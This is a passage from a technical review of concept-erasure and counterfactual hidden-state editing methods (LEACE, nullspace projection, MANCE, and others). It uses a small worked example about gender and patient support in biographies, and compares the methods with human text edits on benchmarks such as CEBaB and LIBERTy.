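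LEACE explicitly holds fixed the average hidden state and every direction in which the edit has no component. It also makes the smallest total change its constraint allows. The calculation doesn't include the concept's correlates, so the claim that they stay fixed is an inference from the small size of the edit and may be wrong.

### Removing a concept or replacing its value

All of these methods remove the concept. This suits adjectives, because a review can do without them, and Feder and colleagues say they want to measure the effect of a concept's existence, not of a change in its value. Removing the concept suits gender less well. The recruiting firm wants to know what the classifier would predict for a man with Nancy Lee's record, and removing gender only shows what it would predict for someone of unspecified gender.

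The two questions also have different numerical answers. In the example, LEACE puts Nancy Lee's vector halfway between those of a typical woman and a typical man with the same $h_2$. A linear classifier's output therefore changes half as much, on average, as it would if she became a man. The vector lands halfway only because half of the biographies are about women. If 90% were, LEACE would turn $(2, 1)$ into $(1.3, 1)$ instead of $(0.5, 1)$, because it keeps the overall average fixed and that average would be closer to the women's. Removing gender would then seem to matter little for women and a lot for men, even though the classifier and the two groups' hidden states would be unchanged.

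Lemberger and Saillenfest replace the value instead. They divide each hidden state into two parts. One, $\mathbf{h}^{\parallel}$, lies in the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and the other, $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$, is at right angles to these and contains no linear information about the concept. To make a male version of Nancy Lee's vector, they keep her $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$ exactly. They then take the men's biographies, fit a linear regression that predicts $\mathbf{h}^{\parallel}$ from $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$, and use its prediction for her:

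$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{male}} = \left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{male}}\,\mathbf{h}^{\perp} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{male}},\;\; \mathbf{h}^{\perp}\right).$$

The two parts are $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the example. Among men, the regression is $h_1 = 0.5h_2 - 1$, so her counterfactual representation is $(-0.5, 1)$. The regression for women gives $(1.5, 1)$. Because the regressions come from real biographies, the new vectors should lie near those of real men or women, which partly answers the worry about vectors that match no text.

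Replacing a concept's value is more informative than erasing it when the concept has more than two values. Lemberger and Saillenfest test replacement on sentences about people described as white, African American or Asian American. They can compare any two groups and see which one the classifier treats worse, whereas erasing race would give only one effect for each sentence. They also apply replacement to the biographies, where the classifier had labelled some male interior designers as architects. After they changed the gender value in these men's vectors to female, the classifier labelled them correctly.

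Nancy Lee's actual $h_1$ is 2, 0.5 more than the regression for women predicts. One could carry this difference over and give her male counterpart $(0, 1)$. Toker and colleagues treat noise this way when they write counterfactual texts. Lemberger and Saillenfest drop the difference. They assume a separate noise term for each value of the concept, so how she deviates from other women can't be used to predict how she would deviate from other men. Their counterfactual representation is therefore the average over the possibilities. They see no reason, given how texts are produced, for a fixed geometric relation between the original and counterfactual vectors.

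This distorts individual effects. Her $h_1$ falls by 2.5, of which 2 is the difference between women and men and 0.5 is the loss of her own deviation. With a linear output, such deviations cancel in an average of signed differences but not in an average of absolute differences, which Lemberger and Saillenfest use for some of their tests. Comparing $(1.5, 1)$ with $(-0.5, 1)$ would avoid the problem, but the starting vector wouldn't be quite hers.

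They argue that the method is theoretically sound because it gives the expected counterfactual in a structural causal model. That is correct for their model, in which gender affects $\mathbf{h}^{\parallel}$ and has no arrow to $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$. But we want to know whether that arrow should be there. If gender influences specialism and specialism influences $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$, then a man's $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$ would have been different had he been a woman. The projection ensures only that $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$ has the same average for both genders, and the causal model also assumes that it has the same spread. So the method holds $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$ fixed by construction and assumes that it contains the correlates.

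### Claiming less for the result

Some recent methods come with no guarantee about the human concept. In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes a way to estimate the effect of, say, a respectful tone on a message's readers. It is based on activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. One takes pairs of messages that differ mainly in tone, subtracts the hidden states within each pair, and finds the few directions that account for most of the differences. A message's position along these directions is its concept coordinate $\mathbf{z}$, and the rest of its hidden state is the residual $\mathbf{r}$. One can then shift $\mathbf{z}$ and leave $\mathbf{r}$ unchanged, or estimate from existing data how responses vary with $\mathbf{z}$ when $\mathbf{r}$ is the same.

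Sood calls the result a "local, representation-dependent linear effect". Another encoder or set of pairs could give a different number, and neither number would be the effect of respect in general. He explains that holding $\mathbf{r}$ fixed removes any influence tone has through something $\mathbf{r}$ records, which brings the estimate closer to a direct effect. It can also introduce bias if tone and $\mathbf{r}$ have an unobserved common cause.

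The directions should pass three checks before they are used to estimate anything. Each half of the pairs should give similar directions, and the directions should track people's ratings of the tone, but not the message's length, sentiment or topic. If they fail, the conclusion is that this encoder has no clean direction for the concept. None of the other methods can produce that result. LEACE, for example, will produce an edit for any concept that has some covariance with the hidden states.

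No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and it still needs edited texts. Someone has to write the pairs, although a modest number may be enough for a whole collection. If the writers tend to make respectful messages longer, the directions will include length, and the checks might not catch this.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) narrows the claim for erasure by describing what LEACE achieves as global linear guardedness. The guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole, so a linear classifier that can't predict gender across all biographies can still predict it among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this in 2020, and in their work on biographies they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen occupation.

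A newer eraser, SPLINCE, names one thing that it will not change. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes it, SPLINCE gives the same protection as LEACE and also preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the label that the classifier has to predict. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats the two methods as members of one family, with a constraint on the concept and, for SPLINCE, a second constraint on the task. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the covariance with gender, $\mathbf{t}$ is the covariance with the label "nurse" and the edit multiplies hidden states by a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, the constraints are

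$$\mathbf{P}\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{0}, \qquad \mathbf{P}\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{t}.$$

This is a linear counterpart to CausaLM's control concept, but it uses an equation to require what CausaLM's training objective only encourages. The equation protects the occupation but not the specialism or the college. The two constraints also conflict if $\mathbf{t}$ is a multiple of $\mathbf{s}$. The first then sends $\mathbf{t}$ to zero while the second requires it to stay unchanged, so no linear edit can both remove gender and keep what the hidden states reveal about who is a nurse.

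## Whether erasing a concept leaves its correlates alone

The conflict between removing gender and keeping the information about nurses in the hidden states requires two covariances to point in the same direction, but a milder version affects every correlate that a linear classifier can predict from the hidden states. So if erasing gender changes a classifier's output, the change may include the effects of those correlates.

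### Erasing gender in the small model

We can see how this happens by extending the small invented model with patient support, though this calculation is not a published result. Let the hidden state of each biography be the pair $\mathbf{h} = (Z, W)$, where the first number records gender and the second records patient support. The classifier's last layer computes $aZ + bW$. The hidden state therefore stores the two attributes separately, each in its own number.

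The covariance of $Z$ with itself is 0.25. Both attributes are present in 40% of biographies and each is present in half, so the covariance of $W$ with $Z$ is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. This makes $\mathbf{s} = (0.25, 0.15)$, and the LEACE formula becomes

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - (Z - 0.5)\,(1,\; 0.6).$$

How far LEACE moves a vector depends only on gender, but it moves the number for patient support too.

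| Biography | Share | Hidden state | After LEACE | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, patient support | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) | $-0.5a - 0.3b$ |
| Woman, no patient support | 10% | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) | $-0.5a - 0.3b$ |
| Man, patient support | 10% | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) | $+0.5a + 0.3b$ |
| Man, no patient support | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) | $+0.5a + 0.3b$ |

Nancy Lee's biography still mentions patient support, but the last layer now receives 0.7 for it instead of 1. Every woman's score changes by $-0.5a - 0.3b$ and every man's by the opposite amount, so the edit removes a gap of $a + 0.6b$, which is the natural effect.

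Other erasers give the same total, because complete linear erasure gives women and men the same average hidden state, and therefore the same average linear score. The methods can still differ in how much they change each biography's score.

For the classifier with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, which ignores the pronouns, erasing gender removes a gap of 1.2 points even though the isolated effect is 0. If the correlation comes from the two websites, the total effect is also 0.

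Setting the first number to 0.5 in every biography and leaving the second alone would remove exactly $a$. But patient support would still predict gender with 80% accuracy, so this edit doesn't erase gender. Nullspace projection removes the number for gender in its first round. The number for patient support still predicts gender, so the second round removes that too. An auditor would measure the isolated effect after one round and the natural effect after running the method to the end.

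Even with a better encoding, complete linear erasure of gender would have to change the number that records patient support, as long as the two correlate in the data. Suppose that after the edit, some linear function of the hidden state still gave the correct value of $W$ for every biography. Its average would be 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so a linear classifier could use it to predict gender, and the erasure would be incomplete.

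### How the rest of the classifier matters

The result holds for average differences in a linear score computed directly from the edited vector. If the classifier converts its score into a probability, equal average scores don't guarantee equal average probabilities, though the probabilities can be close. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and the logistic function, LEACE reduces the gap in average probability from 0.33 to less than 0.001.

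Later layers can make a much larger difference. Suppose a layer after the edit adds $b$ points if the second number is above 0.5. After LEACE, the second number is 0.7 or 1.3 in biographies that mention patient support and −0.3 or 0.3 in the others, so the layer still adds $b$ points only to those that mention it. Erasure therefore removes only $a$ from the gap and leaves the $0.6b$ due to patient support. The same edit measures the natural effect for the original classifier and the isolated effect for this one, although both give every real biography the same score before the edit.

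The example also shows that information about gender can remain despite the guarantee. After LEACE, anyone who guesses "woman" whenever the second number is above 0.5 is still right 80% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because it penalises confident mistakes and the exceptions, at −0.3 and 1.3, lie furthest from 0.5. The best it can do is give every biography a 50% probability of being about a woman. This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, which concerns convex measures of error, not the percentage of correct guesses.

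### Probes that use more than the concept

Unlike LEACE, nullspace projection and CausaLM train classifiers, called probes, to predict a concept from hidden states. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe may use correlated attributes even when it doesn't need them.

The proof assumes conditions that should favour a clean probe, meaning one that uses only the concept's features. The hidden state has separate parts for the concept and for the classifier's main task, and the concept's part is enough to predict the concept perfectly. But training may still produce a probe that also uses the task part, because it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. The proof starts from the clean probe and gives the task features a small weight. If those features help separate the groups among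 the texts closest to the boundary, this widens the margin, because the remaining texts are too far from the boundary for such a small change to bring them within the margin.

Suppose the first number in a hidden state stands for gender and the second for occupation. The woman closest to the boundary is at $(1, 0.5)$ and the closest man is at $(-1, -0.5)$. A probe that uses only the first number has a margin of 1. A probe with weights $(1, 0.5)$ is just as accurate and has a margin of 1.12, so training selects the one that also uses occupation.

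An occupation classifier that uses only the sign of the second number gives the same label to a woman at $(3, 0.5)$ and a man at $(-3, 0.5)$. Removing the tilted probe's direction moves her to $(0.4, -0.8)$ and him to $(-0.8, 1.6)$, so the classifier now gives them different labels. The edit was supposed to remove gender, but it made the classifier's output depend on gender where it didn't before.

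Kumar and colleagues tested for this on four datasets:

- In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never".
- In one set of tweets, the task was to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender.
- In another set of tweets, the task was to predict sentiment, and the concept was the author's race.
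- In a synthetic set, the task was to find sentences that contain a number word, and the concept was the length of the sentence.

They trained each classifier on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so learning to use the concept would not have improved its predictions. They then froze the classifier and applied 20 rounds of nullspace projection to its hidden states. If projection removed only the concept, the classifier's accuracy should have stayed the same.

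Instead, accuracy fell, and fell further when the concept and the task label were correlated. On MultiNLI, the classifier ended up guessing at random at every level of correlation except zero. On the two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic data, it fell to 50% even without a correlation, though more slowly, so some of the damage must come from the number of rounds.

Stopping erasure early can make the classifier more sensitive to sentence length. When the concept and the label matched in 80% of the synthetic sentences, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points on average, more than before any erasure. This is the same mixing as in the example with the two people, measured here by editing real inputs.

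These results are a serious problem for amnesic probing, which erases a concept and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues call such conclusions false, and they are right about the concept's effect apart from the attributes that change with it. The drop shows that the classifier needed something the projection removed, but that could be the features for the classifier's own task rather than the erased concept.

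They also tested adversarial removal, which CausaLM uses when it trains an encoder against a probe. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the percentage of texts in which concept and label matched. It could not be expected to fall further if the encoder kept the task features, because those still predict the concept, just as patient support still predicts gender in the small model. But an encoder that had kept some of the concept could produce the same accuracy. After the training, the classifiers still relied on negation, though less than ordinary ones. On the tweets, adversarial training barely reduced the reliance on gender or race.

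The experiments came before LEACE, and the proof about probes doesn't cover it. LEACE would avoid the damage from running many rounds, but the argument about average hidden states still applies to it.

### Reading the edited vectors as text

Accuracy alone can't show which correlates have changed. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan and colleagues turned edited hidden states back into biographies to see the changes in the text. One language model generates an approximate text from a vector. Another compares that text's vector with the target and revises the text, up to 20 times. The researchers applied this method to 14,560 short biographies and listed the words whose frequency changed most.

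After LEACE, texts from women's biographies used "classrooms", "compassion" and "babies" less often, and "authority" and "adventure" more often. Texts from men's biographies used "elite", "theater" and "mentor" less often, and "colleagues" and "teach" more often. These changes are mostly in the direction predicted by the small model, in which LEACE lowers the number for patient support in women's biographies and raises it in men's.

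The correlates change more visibly when an edit replaces gender instead of erasing it. One original biography describes a Florida lawyer who represents clients on a variety of issues. After an edit with MiMiC, a method that gives one group's hidden states the same averages and covariances as the other's, the biography describes a "Ms." whose practice areas include bankruptcy and family law. A stronger version changes the practice to family law, with child custody among the examples. After erasure with LEACE, the lawyer is still a man with a general practice, so the amount of change depends a good deal on the edit.

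It is harder to say whether the edit or the conversion back into text made each change. Avitan and colleagues compared the results with biographies regenerated from unedited vectors, which accounts for ordinary paraphrasing. But if the edited vector looks more male, the model that writes the text may add details common in men's biographies, even if the vector doesn't contain them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. The word lists also include words that occur as few as five times, so individual words are weaker evidence than the general pattern.

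Human raters' judgements show that the converted texts do not directly reflect the erased vectors. Raters identified the subject as a woman in 85% of the original women's biographies. After LEACE, they identified 26% as being about women, 66% as being about men and only 8% as unclear. Even when a vector lies halfway between the groups, the text converted from it usually needs a pronoun.

### Allowing correlates to predict the concept

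One could also conclude that erasure should not have to make the concept unpredictable. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, argue for this with a language of two verbs. "Walk" appears only in the plural and makes up 30% of the verbs, and "go" appears only in the singular, as "goes", and makes up the other 70%. One number in the hidden state records singular or plural, and another records which verb it is. If we delete the number for singular and plural, the remaining one still contains 0.88 bits of information about it, which is all there is. To remove that too, we would have to delete the verb. (In the small model, patient support contains 0.28 of the 1 bit of information about gender.)

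Guerner and colleagues therefore judge an eraser on hidden states that may never occur. They build each one by combining the part supposed to hold the concept, taken from one text, with the rest of the hidden state from another text, chosen independently. This breaks the correlation, so the rest can predict the concept only if it contains some of the concept. In the small model, this method would pair gender with patient support at random. Deleting the first number would then count as complete erasure, although it removes only $a$ and patient support would still predict gender in real biographies as well as before.

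They found it computationally infeasible to search for the best edit by this standard, so they used the standard to evaluate the directions that LEACE finds. They studied singular and plural verbs in English, masculine and feminine adjectives in French, and opinions of four aspects of a restaurant in CEBaB, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. On average, LEACE removed 64% of the information about the concept and kept 83% of the other information about the next word. The direction it removed also contained 23% of that other information. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because different parts of a hidden state can contain the same information. Since the removed part was a single direction, the researchers infer that the concepts were strongly correlated with other features.

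LEACE had a clear success with singular and plural verbs in English that isn't visible in the averages. It preserved essentially all the other information in both models. When the researchers changed only the direction for verb number to make the models prefer a singular or plural verb, the models chose the intended form nearly as often as the original models chose the correct one. For one of the restaurant aspects, however, LEACE kept only 60% of the other information.

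The difference makes sense, because whether a verb is singular is nearly unrelated to which verb it is, while a reviewer who hated the food is likely to be negative about other things too. The differences $d_k$ in the formula for the natural effect, $a + \sum_k b_k d_k$, are therefore close to zero for the verbs, so erasure comes close to the isolated effect. There is less reason to expect this for gender in biographies, where many other attributes vary with it. The measurement also covers only information that affects the next word, so it could miss damage to an attribute that matters to a classifier.

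### Staying among natural hidden states

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to protect the correlates without listing them. They assume that the hidden states of real texts lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, an edit that moves along the surface should do less damage to other concepts than one that leaves it.

Their method trains a small neural network as a probe and finds the direction in which each hidden state would have to move to change the probe's prediction. It then calculates the main directions in which the nearest hidden states of real inputs vary, and keeps only the part of the move that lies in those directions. It limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to these neighbours. The method repeats this many times and retrains the probe every eight rounds. Before these rounds, MANCE++ applies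 LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance between the groups.

The researchers tested it in 119 settings. In 39 of them, they erased gender, sycophancy or safety from the hidden states of 13 language models. The other 80 used photographs of celebrities. To check for damage, they chose a control concept for each setting, such as occupation when they erased gender, and trained a new probe to predict the control after the edit. They compared methods at fixed limits on how far accuracy on the control could fall. The table gives the results for text. "Excess" is a new probe's accuracy in predicting the erased concept minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, in percentage points, averaged over the settings within the limit.

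| Method | Excess, control loses at most 1 point | Settings within limit | Excess, control loses at most 5 points | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| Nullspace projection | 14.1 | 38 | 13.7 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

LEACE does badly partly because the new probe is a neural network, and LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. The unconstrained version of MANCE is a more informative comparison. It stays within the limits less often and removes less of the concept. This supports the idea behind MANCE, but the unconstrained version also used one step size for all hidden states, so the manifold may not account for the whole difference.

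Correlated controls were still harder to protect. For the photographs, the researchers used as controls either the five attributes least correlated with the erased one or the five most correlated. MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 19 with the most correlated. With a 3-point limit, the figures were 40 and 34.

The gender results are more surprising. When occupation could lose up to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to guessing the more common gender for 12 of the 13 language models. A result like this is impossible in the small model if the probes are good enough. Patient support matches gender in 80% of biographies, so anyone who can recover patient support from the edited vector with a 5% error rate can use it to guess gender correctly at least 75% of the time. To bring every possible gender classifier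 down to 50%, the edit would have to raise that error rate to at least 30%.

The results on real biographies don't have to conflict with this arithmetic, because probes already get some occupations wrong before the edit, and occupation may match gender less closely than patient support does in the small model. But the gender probe may also have missed information that was still there, as logistic regression does after LEACE in the small model. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the probe, and that they checked for damage only to the control concepts they had chosen.

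Even a perfect result for a control concept would not show that the edit held that concept fixed for the classifier under audit. After LEACE in the small model, a newly trained probe can still identify patient support in every biography, so this test shows no damage. But the original linear classifier receives 0.7 instead of 1 for Nancy Lee, which lowers her score by $0.3b$. This happens because the audited classifier keeps its old weights and can't adapt to the edited vectors as a new probe can.

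### Fitting the eraser to balanced texts

An auditor who wants the isolated effect can fit the eraser to texts in which the correlate doesn't vary with the concept. Suppose we fit LEACE only to biographies that mention patient support. The second number is then always 1, so its covariance with gender is zero, and LEACE changes only the first number. If we apply this edit to the whole collection, every biography keeps its value for patient support and the gap falls by exactly $a$. Reweighting the biographies so that patient support is equally common for women and men gives the same result.

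Ravfogel and colleagues had already done something similar when they trained each gender classifier on a single occupation. Kumar and colleagues also hold the task label constant when they need a clean probe for comparison. They recommend a further check that would suit any eraser: applying it to a classifier known not to use the concept and seeing whether the classifier starts to use it.

After balanced fitting, patient support still predicts gender with 80% accuracy. This is a problem for someone who wants to hide gender from a classifier, but not for someone who only wants to measure how much the classifier relies on it. The greater difficulty, as with CausaLM's control concepts, is that the auditor has to know which correlates to balance, whereas part of the appeal of editing hidden states was that nobody had to list them. She also needs labels for the correlates, and the overlap problem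 returns when there are many.

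## What happens when text edits and hidden-state edits are compared

When a text is easy to edit, researchers can use the edit to check a hidden-state method. They change the concept in the text, change it in the hidden state of the original text, and compare how far each change moves the classifier's output. If the results differ, the methods may be measuring different effects, or one may be measuring its effect badly. Researchers can ask whether the results would still differ if both methods worked perfectly. In the small model they would, because a pronoun swap measures the isolated effect of gender, while complete linear erasure removes the natural effect.

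### Swapping names in synthetic sentences

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the two kinds of edit on EEEC+, a set of 40,000 two-sentence texts they generated from templates. One sentence describes a named person's mood or situation, and the other is neutral padding. In their example, Heidi is in an "amazing" situation. The text edit replaces "Heidi" with "Hugh" and "her" with "him", and leaves every other word unchanged. The hidden-state edit uses their regression for men to replace the gender part of the original text's vector.

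A classifier then predicts the person's mood as joy, fear, sadness, anger or neutral. The researchers trained one version on balanced texts, in which mood and gender are unrelated, and another on a set in which women are the subjects of 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the rest. They did the same for race, and tested every version on balanced texts. They measured an effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the five probabilities, so 1 is a complete change of prediction. The last column of the table gives the same measure for the difference between the predictions after the text edit and after the hidden-state edit.

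| Concept and training texts | Effect of text edit | Effect of hidden-state edit | Gap between the two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.158 |
| Gender, correlated with mood | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Race, correlated with mood | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

With balanced training, using gender would not help the classifier, because an adjective in the text determines the mood. The hidden-state edit accordingly shows almost no effect, but the text edit shows one twelve times as large, probably because a new name changes more than gender. The lists of names include Queen, Princess, Misty, Moses and Cleveland, which have other associations. BERT's vector also changes with any change of wording, and some of that change will affect the mood scores by chance. The measure ignores the direction of these effects, so they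 add up instead of cancelling.

So the 0.159 is mostly a response to a different name, and it would remain even if both methods worked perfectly. The comparison has no control to show how much of it is due to gender. One could replace Heidi with Claire, another woman's name from the same list, and subtract the response to that change.

With correlated training, both effects are larger, as expected for a classifier that has learned to use gender, and the hidden-state effect is now larger than the text-edit effect. In the correlated texts, half of the women are joyful and only 6% of the men are. If the researchers fitted the hidden-state edit to those texts as well, the difference between the average woman's vector and the average man's would include a difference in joy. Turning Heidi's vector into a man's would then remove some of the joy, while the text edit leaves the word "amazing" in place.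 LEACE produced the same mixing with patient support. The regression also discards each text's deviation from the average, which increases any measure that ignores direction.

Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small fraction of bad cases causes the excess. They ranked the texts from the smallest gap between the two predictions to the largest. For gender, the individual effects of the two edits correlate above 0.75 in the first 66% of texts and above 0.5 in the first 91%. They say this helps build confidence in the method. But two edits that start from the same prediction and end at nearly the same prediction must have nearly the same effect, so the ranking itself produces much of the agreement. The ranking also requires the edited text, which the method is meant to replace.

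The last column of the table shows weaker agreement. After correlated training, the prediction for the edited vector differs from the prediction for the edited text by 0.237 on average, while the prediction for the original text differs from it by only 0.225. Assuming that swapping the names has no effect is therefore slightly more accurate than using the hidden-state edit, and for race the difference is larger. This comparison is partly unfair to the method, since no change to the gender direction can anticipate the effect of a particular name. Still, the two kinds of edit can agree poorly on individual texts even when their averages are similar, such as 0.225 and 0.280.

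The edit changes gender. A gender classifier gave the edited vector and the edited text the same label about 94% of the time. But the edit also changes other things, which is easier to see with single words. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied the method to word vectors and looked up the word nearest to each edited vector. "King" became "queen" and "bridesmaids" became "groomsmen", but "maids" became "laborers", "dress" became "jersey" and "feminist" became "marxist".

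### The same comparison on restaurant reviews

On CEBaB, the text effects come from human edits that keep the opinions of the other three aspects fixed, as far as we can tell from the labels. Lemberger and Saillenfest measured how much each edit changed the star rating predicted by a linear classifier on top of BERT. They also tried matching. Instead of editing a review, this method finds another real review with the labels the edited version should have, then takes the difference between the predictions for the original review and its match.

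| Aspect | Bad to good: text edit | Hidden-state edit | Matching | Bad to unmentioned: text edit | Hidden-state edit | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The researchers describe the hidden-state results as "well-aligned" with the text edits. For a change from bad to good, the order of the four aspects is the same. But the hidden-state effect of service is about 50% larger than the text effect. An auditor who relied on the hidden-state edits would conclude that service matters to the classifier nearly as much as food.

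A plausible explanation is that diners who get bad service tend to be unhappy about other things too. The average vectors for good-service and bad-service reviews would then also differ in general satisfaction, and the edit would transfer some of that difference. General satisfaction is probably prominent in BERT's vectors because BERT had already learned to predict stars. The matching results support this explanation. Matching, like the text edit, is meant to hold the other three opinions fixed, and it gives 1.46 for service, close to the text edit's 1.36. If this explanation is right, much of the gap arises because the hidden-state edit changes general satisfaction along with service, and a better regression would not close it. A good test would be to fit the edit to reviews in which the other opinions are balanced.

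The explanation doesn't work for noise, where the hidden-state effect is smaller than the text effect even though including general satisfaction should have made it larger. Diners mention noise less than any other aspect, and the estimate of 0.53 had a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs. The gap looks more like estimation error than a sign that the two methods measure different effects.

Matching loses most of its advantage when the change removes an opinion. For reviews that originally complained about the service, the hidden-state edit gives 0.85, the text edit 0.84 and matching 0.66. So neither matching nor the hidden-state edit is reliably closer than the text edit.

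### Biographies without a measured text effect

For the biographies, Lemberger and Saillenfest compared lists instead of sizes. De-Arteaga and colleagues had swapped the pronouns and listed ten pairs of occupations between which the classifier's mistakes depended on gender. The hidden-state edit recovered eight of the ten. Among male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after their vectors became female, it had originally called 38% architects. (The published percentages for interior designers would fit a group of only 39 men.)

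This agreement can't show which effect the hidden-state edit measures. A classifier could confuse male interior designers with architects because of the pronouns, or because the men write more about buildings. The pronoun swap leaves the information about buildings unchanged, while the hidden-state edit may not, but either edit could put this pair of professions on the list. Telling the two effects apart would require running both edits on the same classifier and comparing the sizes of the effects.

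In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every vector to the training data, with the same occupation as the original. This taught the classifier to ignore the edit, and the measured effect of gender fell from 0.088 to 0.003. But the average gap between men's and women's chances of a correct label within the same occupation fell only from 0.070 to 0.060.

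These results would still differ with better estimation because they come from different comparisons. The hidden-state effect compares a biography with an altered copy that keeps most of its vector, while the gap compares the biographies of real men and real women, which differ in many other ways. A recruiting firm that saw only the 0.003 figure might think it had solved the problem, even though its applicants would hardly notice a change.

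### Seven methods on CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues used the human edits to compare six published explanation methods with a simple matching baseline. They used each method to predict how the classifier's output would change for an individual review, and measured the error in three ways. Cosine distance measures only the error in direction, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one. The norm difference measures only the error in size, and L2 distance reflects both. For example, suppose a text edit lowers the probability of one star by 0.3 and raises that of five stars by 0.3. An estimate of −0.1 and +0.1 has a cosine distance of 0 but is a third of the right size, while an estimate of +0.3 and −0.3 has a norm difference of 0 but the opposite direction.

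The baseline did best at capturing both direction and size. Nullspace projection tied with it on direction alone. S-Learner was the only other method to match the best score on any measure. It fits a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four opinions, then changes one opinion in the regression. Abraham and colleagues conclude that most of the methods can't beat a simple baseline and that researchers need better methods.

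That conclusion is fair if the goal is to predict the human edits, but some of the methods measure something different. One of them subtracts the average output for reviews with bad service from the average for reviews with good service. This difference is the natural effect, which includes the influence of whatever else those reviewers liked. Matching on all four labels removes that influence. In the small model, matching would compare a woman's biography that mentions patient support with a man's that also mentions it, which gives $a$.

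Nullspace projection and CausaLM can only remove a concept. For a review that complains about the service, each gives the same estimate whether the text edit makes the service good or deletes the complaint. On average, the first edit raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars and the second by 0.89, so no single estimate can be right for both. A single estimate can still have the right direction, since both edits usually raise the rating. This may be why nullspace projection did well on direction but not on size.

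CausaLM has the same limitation and did worse, so removal can't be the whole explanation. Abraham and colleagues point out that nullspace projection and matching both use the original classifier, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. They suggest that a close connection to the original classifier helps. Matching and S-Learner also received more information than the other methods, namely the target value and a prediction of all four opinions.

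Lemberger and Saillenfest later tested their hidden-state edit in almost the same way. Their version of matching was weaker than the original because their model predicted the opinions correctly only 68% of the time.

| Method | Direction (cosine) | Size (norm difference) | Both (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Matching | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Hidden-state edit | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

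They conclude that the hidden-state edit gives better estimates overall. It estimates the size of effects more accurately, but not their direction, and the L2 errors varied by more than 0.1 between runs. On direction, both methods score much closer to random guessing than to perfect accuracy. Averages over hundreds of reviews may still be useful, but neither method is a good guide to why a particular review got its rating.

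### Why edits by language models did worse on LIBERTy

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Yair Gat and colleagues had a language model edit the CEBaB reviews. According to Toker and colleagues, these edits predicted the effects of the human edits better than matching did. On LIBERTy, matching did better than model edits. The reference there is a total effect, which holds the persona, the template and the noise fixed but lets the concept's consequences change.

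Toker and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the texts, and they compared several ways of matching. Their error score is the mean of the three distances, averaged over five classifiers.

| Method | Nurse interviews | Medical posts | Job applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Matching on similar concept predictions | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
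| Matching on the same concept values | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Matching with general sentence vectors | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Toker and colleagues think the reference effects explain the reversal. People and language models edit reviews in much the same way, so methods that imitate human editors score well on CEBaB. On LIBERTy, a good estimate has to follow the causal model, which helps matching because the texts it uses come from that model.

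Gemini did worst on the medical posts, where changing a concept has hardly any consequences for an ordinary edit to leave out. In their causal graph, only two of the seven symptoms, sensitivity to light and nasal congestion, affect another symptom, which in both cases is headache. For the other five, a careful edit and the structural counterfactual should change the same thing. Gemini did best on the nurse interviews, where a change of gender can alter the nurse's licence, department and seniority. If leaving out such consequences were the main reason, Gemini should have done worst where a concept has the most of them.

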